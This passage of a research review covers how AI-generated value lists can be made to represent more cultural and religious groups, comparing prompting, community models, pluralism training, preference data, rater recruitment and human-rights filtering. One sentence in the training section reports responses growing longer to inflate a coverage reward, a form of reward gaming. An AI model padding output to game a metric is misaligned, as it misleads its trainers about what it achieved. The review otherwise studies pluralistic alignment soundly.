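These groups are types of commenter rather than countries, faiths or ethnic communities, and all the comments concern American regulations. The models' feedback was also more general than people's and contained fewer arguments from personal experience, which may partly explain the low overlap. Still, the study shows that researchers can measure overlap for each group and find differences that an average would hide. Researchers could do the same for the care-home list by collecting considerations separately from, say, Ahmadi, Catholic and non-religious carers, and publishing a coverage figure for each.

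## Ways to widen a list, and what they cost

A developer who published separate coverage figures for Ahmadi, Catholic and non-religious carers might find that the list served one group much worse than the others. The four main ways to fill such a gap are naming the group in the prompt, combining models trained on different communities, training one model to give several viewpoints, and collecting data from more people. Researchers have measured the effects of all four, but mostly on survey answers and chatbot replies.

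### Naming a country in the prompt

Changing the prompt costs almost nothing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four ways of doing so, for 13 countries:

- ask in the country's language without naming the country;
- mention that the user comes from the country;
- tell the model to answer as a person from the country;
- ask the model to predict how a person from the country would answer.

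The study measures the distance between a model's answer and the country's answers to the same survey question, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a plain English prompt, the distance averaged 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance compared with the plain English prompt. A negative figure means the distance grew.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person | Predict a person's answer |
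|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it did no better than role play. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini improved slightly more but gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the questions.

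These figures probably understate the benefit, because the study compares a single answer with a whole country's spread of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a country say yes to a question. A model that switches from no to yes reduces its distance only from 0.6 to 0.4, and no single answer could get closer.

The gains were largest on religiosity, gender roles and attitudes to work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. The result on religiosity is encouraging for getting models to include religious duties, though none of the questions asked for a list. A developer could try asking "What would people in Jordan consider here?" instead of telling the model to be Jordanian. But when GPT-4o wrote norms for film plots, naming the country did not make them significantly more accurate or specific. The developer also has to know which group to name,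 and naming a country would do little to bring in the values of a minority within it.

### Combining models trained on different communities

Cultural prompting relies on what a single model already associates with a group. Modular Pluralism, which Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds models that have learned from particular communities. Fu and colleagues describe a process with three steps:

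1. Train a separate model on text from each community.
2. Give the user's question to all of these models.
3. Have another model merge their answers into one response.

Fu and colleagues built a version of this system with six community models, each a variant of Mistral-7B, and used Qwen3-14B to merge the answers. They tested it on the situations they had adapted from ValuePrism. A language model trained to detect when one text implies another estimated the probability that a response expressed the reference views, and the score is the average of these estimates. The system scored 39.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 got the same score when simply prompted for several perspectives. A strong general model can therefore now match this version of the 2024 design.

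The comparison doesn't show how much the community models contributed, because Fu and colleagues did not report a score for Qwen3-14B on its own. The method also needs enough text from each community to train a model. That much text would be hard to find for a group as small as Norway's Ahmadi Muslims, and what such a group publishes may reflect its official norms more than its members' views. Even a good community model can't guarantee coverage, since the merging model may leave out an unusual point or combine it with a more general one.

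### Training one model to give several viewpoints

Fu and colleagues propose to replace the separate models with one that gives several viewpoints without being asked. Their training method works like this:

1. The model first learns a format from 16,000 examples, each with a list of perspectives and a summary.
2. It then writes several responses to the same situation.
3. A similarity model pairs the perspectives in each response with the reference perspectives. Two perspectives form a pair only if each is the other's closest match, so one vague statement can't count as a match for several references.
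4. Each response earns a reward, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely.

Leaving aside that the rewards rise in steps, the calculation is roughly:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

Coverage here is measured against the reference perspectives, and uniqueness is the share of the response's own perspectives that are distinct. The uniqueness reward was necessary because, without it, responses kept getting longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model inflating its coverage with extra text.

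The reference perspectives determine what the model learns. Suppose the references for the care-home decision are the mother's safety, her independence, the caregiver's well-being, a duty to see that she is well looked after and a duty to respect her wishes. A well-formatted response that lists all five scores 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 2.0. If the response replaces the duty to respect her wishes with a duty to obey God, it covers four of the five and scores 1.7. Adding the duty to God as a sixth item would not raise the score, so training does not encourage the model to mention this duty and discourages it from replacing a listed perspective with it.

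The measured gains from training are large but depend on the test. On the ValuePrism situations, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without such a request, well above GPT-5.4's 39.2. Fu and colleagues also used an adapted version of OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people. Some of the improvement carried over to this test, where training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 0.441.

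### Collecting preferences from more countries

Better training therefore needs better data, but recruiting people from more countries isn't enough if they all choose from the same narrow set of answers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and picked their favourite of four answers to each. One answer was an ordinary response from Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected and edited the other three so that two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and the third was balanced.

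The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and GPT-4o classified the values in their answers. In all five countries, people's preferences were spread over both axes of the cultural map. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression region, which contained only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

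Part of the human spread may be noise. Each person saw about 14 requests related to the two axes, or around seven per axis if evenly divided. Someone who chose at random among the three edited answers would typically end up about 0.15 away from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, so a person with no real preference could land on either side of the middle. Noise of this kind would not explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

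This leaning limits what developers can learn from preference data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate answer is secular, developers can't learn about this difference from their choices. When models generated four candidates independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30 per cent included one with survival values.

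The remedy is to have one model write all four answers together, instructed to make them "represent diverse values". Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the two figures to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction named no particular values. The models could evidently express these values but seldom did so by default.

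The researchers tested whether the new candidates made preferences easier to learn by training models to favour each end of the two axes. Models trained on the new candidates beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while those trained on independently generated candidates won only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that the data can teach a model such preferences, but not that real users would be happier with the trained models.

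Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement over the same answers. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. GPT-4's output for ValuePrism cost $1,043.80, which would pay one annotator for about 37 hours at the lowest rate.

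Value lists might gain less from the new sampling method than chatbot replies did. ValuePrism's prompt to GPT-4 already called for opposing values in one response, which has a similar effect. Kaleido might gain more, because it starts from its 100 most probable candidates, many of which are likely to be similar. In either case, the model still determines what counts as diverse, so people would have to check whether the list included their views.

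### Which raters to recruit

Recruiting by age, gender and ethnicity alone may miss cultural differences. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight datasets of safety ratings, out of 1,062 candidates, that recorded both raters' demographics and their geographical background. In six of the eight, the cultural zone of a rater's country helped to predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics. Adding cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by a modest average of about 5 per cent across the eight datasets.

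A small average effect can still matter for particular items. The researchers divided the cultural map into quarters and looked for items that only one quarter would call unsafe. They calculated a score for each quarter:

score = probability that most people in this quarter would call the item unsafe × probability that most people in each of the other quarters would not

An item counted as culturally sensitive if its score was above 0.5. One comment attacked the Catholic Church. All five raters from the quarter with traditional and self-expression values found it harmful, while none of the eight from the quarter with secular and self-expression values did. If no other quarters rated the comment, its score is 0.984 × 0.998, or about 0.98.

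About 10 per cent of items met the standard in most of the datasets. A dataset without raters from the quarter concerned would probably label such items safe. But the standard is easy to meet with very few votes. If two of three raters in one quarter call an item unsafe and all eight in another call it safe, the item scores 0.69, which meets the standard. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the share of sensitive items to about 3 per cent.

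Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from all four quarters as well as by demographics. They also tested whether models could replace the raters. On the only dataset they tested that had ratings from all four quarters, the models did not consistently do better than labelling every item unsafe. A trained model was slightly better than flagging everything at finding the items that need a culturally mixed group of raters, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.67 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

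A value list might benefit from the same kind of recruitment, but a person's country is a crude guide to their values. When a dataset doesn't record people's values, Saakyan and colleagues suggest using the country where each person has lived longest or was born. An Ahmadi woman who grew up in Norway would then count only as Norwegian.

### When naming a group produces a stereotype

All these methods can add considerations that misrepresent the people they are meant to include. The risk is clearest with cultural prompting. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* cites a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, who found that naming a country could lead models to give stereotyped justifications. It also cites Wang and colleagues' argument that replacing human participants with models can misportray identity groups. In the film-plot study, GPT-4o's predictions also sometimes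 relied on stereotypes.

Stereotyping could improve a model's survey scores. Naming a country helped most on religiosity and gender roles, where many countries have a strong reputation. If most people in a country are religious, a model that answers as if everyone were religious will get closer to the country's average answer. A value list based on the same assumption would misdescribe those who aren't. In the care-home case, naming Pakistan in the prompt might add family honour and a daughter-in-law's duty to provide care, but omit the view of the women in Norway who thought that expectation unfair.

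Asking people directly reduces this risk, provided that the questions cover their own values as well as their community's, as Re³Culture's did.

### How much approval an added view costs

Even an accurate addition can make a list less popular. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured this for 20 contested political issues in the United States. They recruited 7,434 people, who each gave their own position on four issues and rated one AI response on each. Some responses argued for one side, while balanced ones had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. The average approval scores for GPT-5.4's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

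| Response | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative arguments only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal arguments only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Adding the other side's arguments lowered approval by 0.06 among people who had previously read only their own side's, and raised it by 0.21 among people whose side had been missing. Including both sides therefore seems worthwhile when the groups are of similar size.

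Adding a view held by a small minority can lower average approval. If a tenth of readers hold the missing view, adding it changes the average by 0.1 × 0.21 − 0.9 × 0.06, or −0.033. The average rises only if the group makes up more than about 22 per cent of readers. A developer who optimised average approval would therefore leave out smaller groups' views, even though each member would gain far more than any other reader would lose. An extra line in a value list would probably bother readers less than a whole paragraph for the other side, but the study didn't test this.

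The drop in approval also varied by issue. A balanced response lost 26 per cent of conservatives' approval on abortion and 14 per cent of liberals' approval on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large losses to people objecting to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Fairness ratings fell by at most 2 per cent on average, so some people apparently disliked a response they still considered fair.

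Because of this difference, developers who test a wider list with approval or agreement ratings would probably penalise a minority's values more than if they asked whether each item is reasonable to consider.

### Reasons that nobody holds

A model that generates considerations on every side may invent some. Sorensen and colleagues compare this to false balance in news reporting, where journalists present two sides as equally credible when only one is. They tested Kaleido on 20 situations they wrote themselves, ten of them bad, including genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten good, such as making a friend smile. They could think of no reasonable value that would support the bad actions or oppose the good ones. Kaleido generated no support for the bad actions and no opposition to the good ones.

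Sorensen and colleagues call this evidence limited, and there are several reasons to agree. Even if the 20 cases were a random sample of clear-cut situations, finding no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14 per cent. The wording also made the test easier, because six of the ten descriptions of bad actions explicitly rule out a justification, as in "Killing someone without cause" and "Breaking a promise without a good reason". Contrived reasons, such as the tenant's supposed duty to tip the landlord in ValuePrism, are more likely when an action is odd or only mildly wrong.

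The study also doesn't report the results of this test for Kaleido's looser settings, which admit more items and so are more likely to include contrived ones. Other attempts to widen lists may also add contrived items. For instance, Fu and colleagues had a language model add perspectives to situations until each had five, but some of those situations may not have five perspectives that anyone holds.

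Researchers can also mistake real values for invented ones. Sorensen and colleagues decided which situations had no reasonable second side by trying to think of one. This method is uncontroversial for genocide, but a secular researcher might fail to think of a religious objection to an ordinary act and treat the objection as invented. Researchers can separate rare values from invented ones by asking members of the relevant group whether they know anyone who holds them.

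### Do wider values bring rights violations?

Some values are both real and objectionable. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, argue that as models represent more cultures, they also become more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs. They gave World Values Survey questions to five models and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 were closer to these countries than BLOOM and Qwen were. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter. The table shows the percentage of answers that did:

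| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. That figure is the gap in percentage points between them and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. The gap with GPT-3.5, which they describe as the most WEIRD model, is only 0.1 points for Qwen and 1.7 for BLOOM. Under the Southeast Asian charter, both had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did best, but the five models also differ in size, age and training, so the results do not show that its Western leaning was the reason.

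The examples support the same conclusion. BLOOM's answers agreed with the statement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, but so did GPT-3.5's. Answers from both BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed with the statement that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

The judges' errors make small gaps harder to interpret. The judges were right on 91 per cent of the 150 answers that people had checked. Their mistakes were mostly on answers that the human checkers had also disagreed about, mainly those concerning gender equality and discrimination. A human-rights filter for value lists would most need to be reliable on these subjects.

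The scoring also treated some descriptions as violations. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But saying that elections are unfair doesn't imply approval of the unfairness. A filter that made the same mistake could remove an item simply because it reports a harmful belief.

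### Human rights as a common standard

Whatever the study's weaknesses, some people do believe that a husband may control where his wife goes, and a developer has to decide what to do with that belief. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) propose human rights as a standard for such decisions. They argue that human rights come closer than other candidates to an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people can accept from within different moral traditions.

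They point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union as well as Western powers. More countries helped shape two further agreements in 1966, after many colonies had become independent. Scholars have found some support for these rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. People have also claimed the rights for themselves, for example in Indigenous movements and the Arab Spring.

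A relativist would object that what one society regards as a violation may be legitimate in another, so nobody should impose Western ideas of rights elsewhere. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply with the political theorist Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality", which holds that human rights are a minimal response to values that many cultures share and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. Societies can still differ over how to apply them. A related objection is that human rights serve Western power. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western states have sometimes used them this way, but point out that anti-colonial movements used them too.

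The relativist position also has an internal difficulty, because its rule against imposing one society's values on another is itself supposed to apply to every society. "Society" may be the wrong unit too, since the people a norm restricts often reject it. A developer who calls a husband's control over his wife "the local value" is siding with husbands who support that control against wives who object to it.

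Agreement on general principles settles fewer cases than it seems to. Nearly everyone can accept that men and women have equal dignity and still disagree about whether expecting a daughter-in-law to care for her husband's parents violates it. Prabhakaran and colleagues claim only that respect for human rights is necessary, not that rights cover all of ethics. Rights are therefore better suited to limiting what an AI system recommends than to deciding everything that belongs on a list.

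### Describing a value without endorsing it

One answer to the dispute is that a list only reports which values people hold, whether or not those values are right. There is also a practical argument for this. A woman whose relatives expect her to nurse her husband's father can't think through her decision with a list that omits this expectation. Filtering it out as discriminatory would make the list less useful to the person the filter was supposed to protect.

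The answer works only if later users also treat the items as descriptions, and existing systems don't always do so. Sorensen and colleagues show how Kaleido's lists can produce a verdict on an action. The system multiplies each item's relevance by its direction, with supporting items counting as positive and opposing ones as negative, and adds the results. Suppose a husband insists on always knowing where his wife is, and the list contains these items with invented scores:

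| Consideration | Relevance | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wife's freedom | 0.9 | opposes | −0.9 |
| Trust between partners | 0.6 | opposes | −0.6 |
| A husband's right to know where his wife is | 0.8 | supports | +0.8 |

Without the last item, the total is −1.5, a clear verdict against the husband. Including it raises the total to −0.7. The item may have entered the list as a report of what some husbands think, but the calculation treats it as a reason in their favour. Kaleido lets users set an item's weight to zero, so a developer could keep the item on the list and exclude it from the verdict. Someone would have to decide which items to exclude, and could use human rights as a guide.

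Wording also affects whether an item seems to endorse a value or only report it. "A husband's right to know where his wife is" sounds like a right he has. "Some husbands believe they are entitled to know where their wives are, and many women reject this" reports the belief and the disagreement. Some ValuePrism items begin with phrases like "Some might argue", but many state a right or duty outright. A model trained on those items cannot distinguish the ones that were meant only as reports.

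Saying who holds a value makes the description clearer but can also turn it into a stereotype. An entry that begins "Pakistani families believe" would be wrong about many of them. One that begins "About half of the carers interviewed in this community" would be safer, but a developer can write that only after interviewing carers there.
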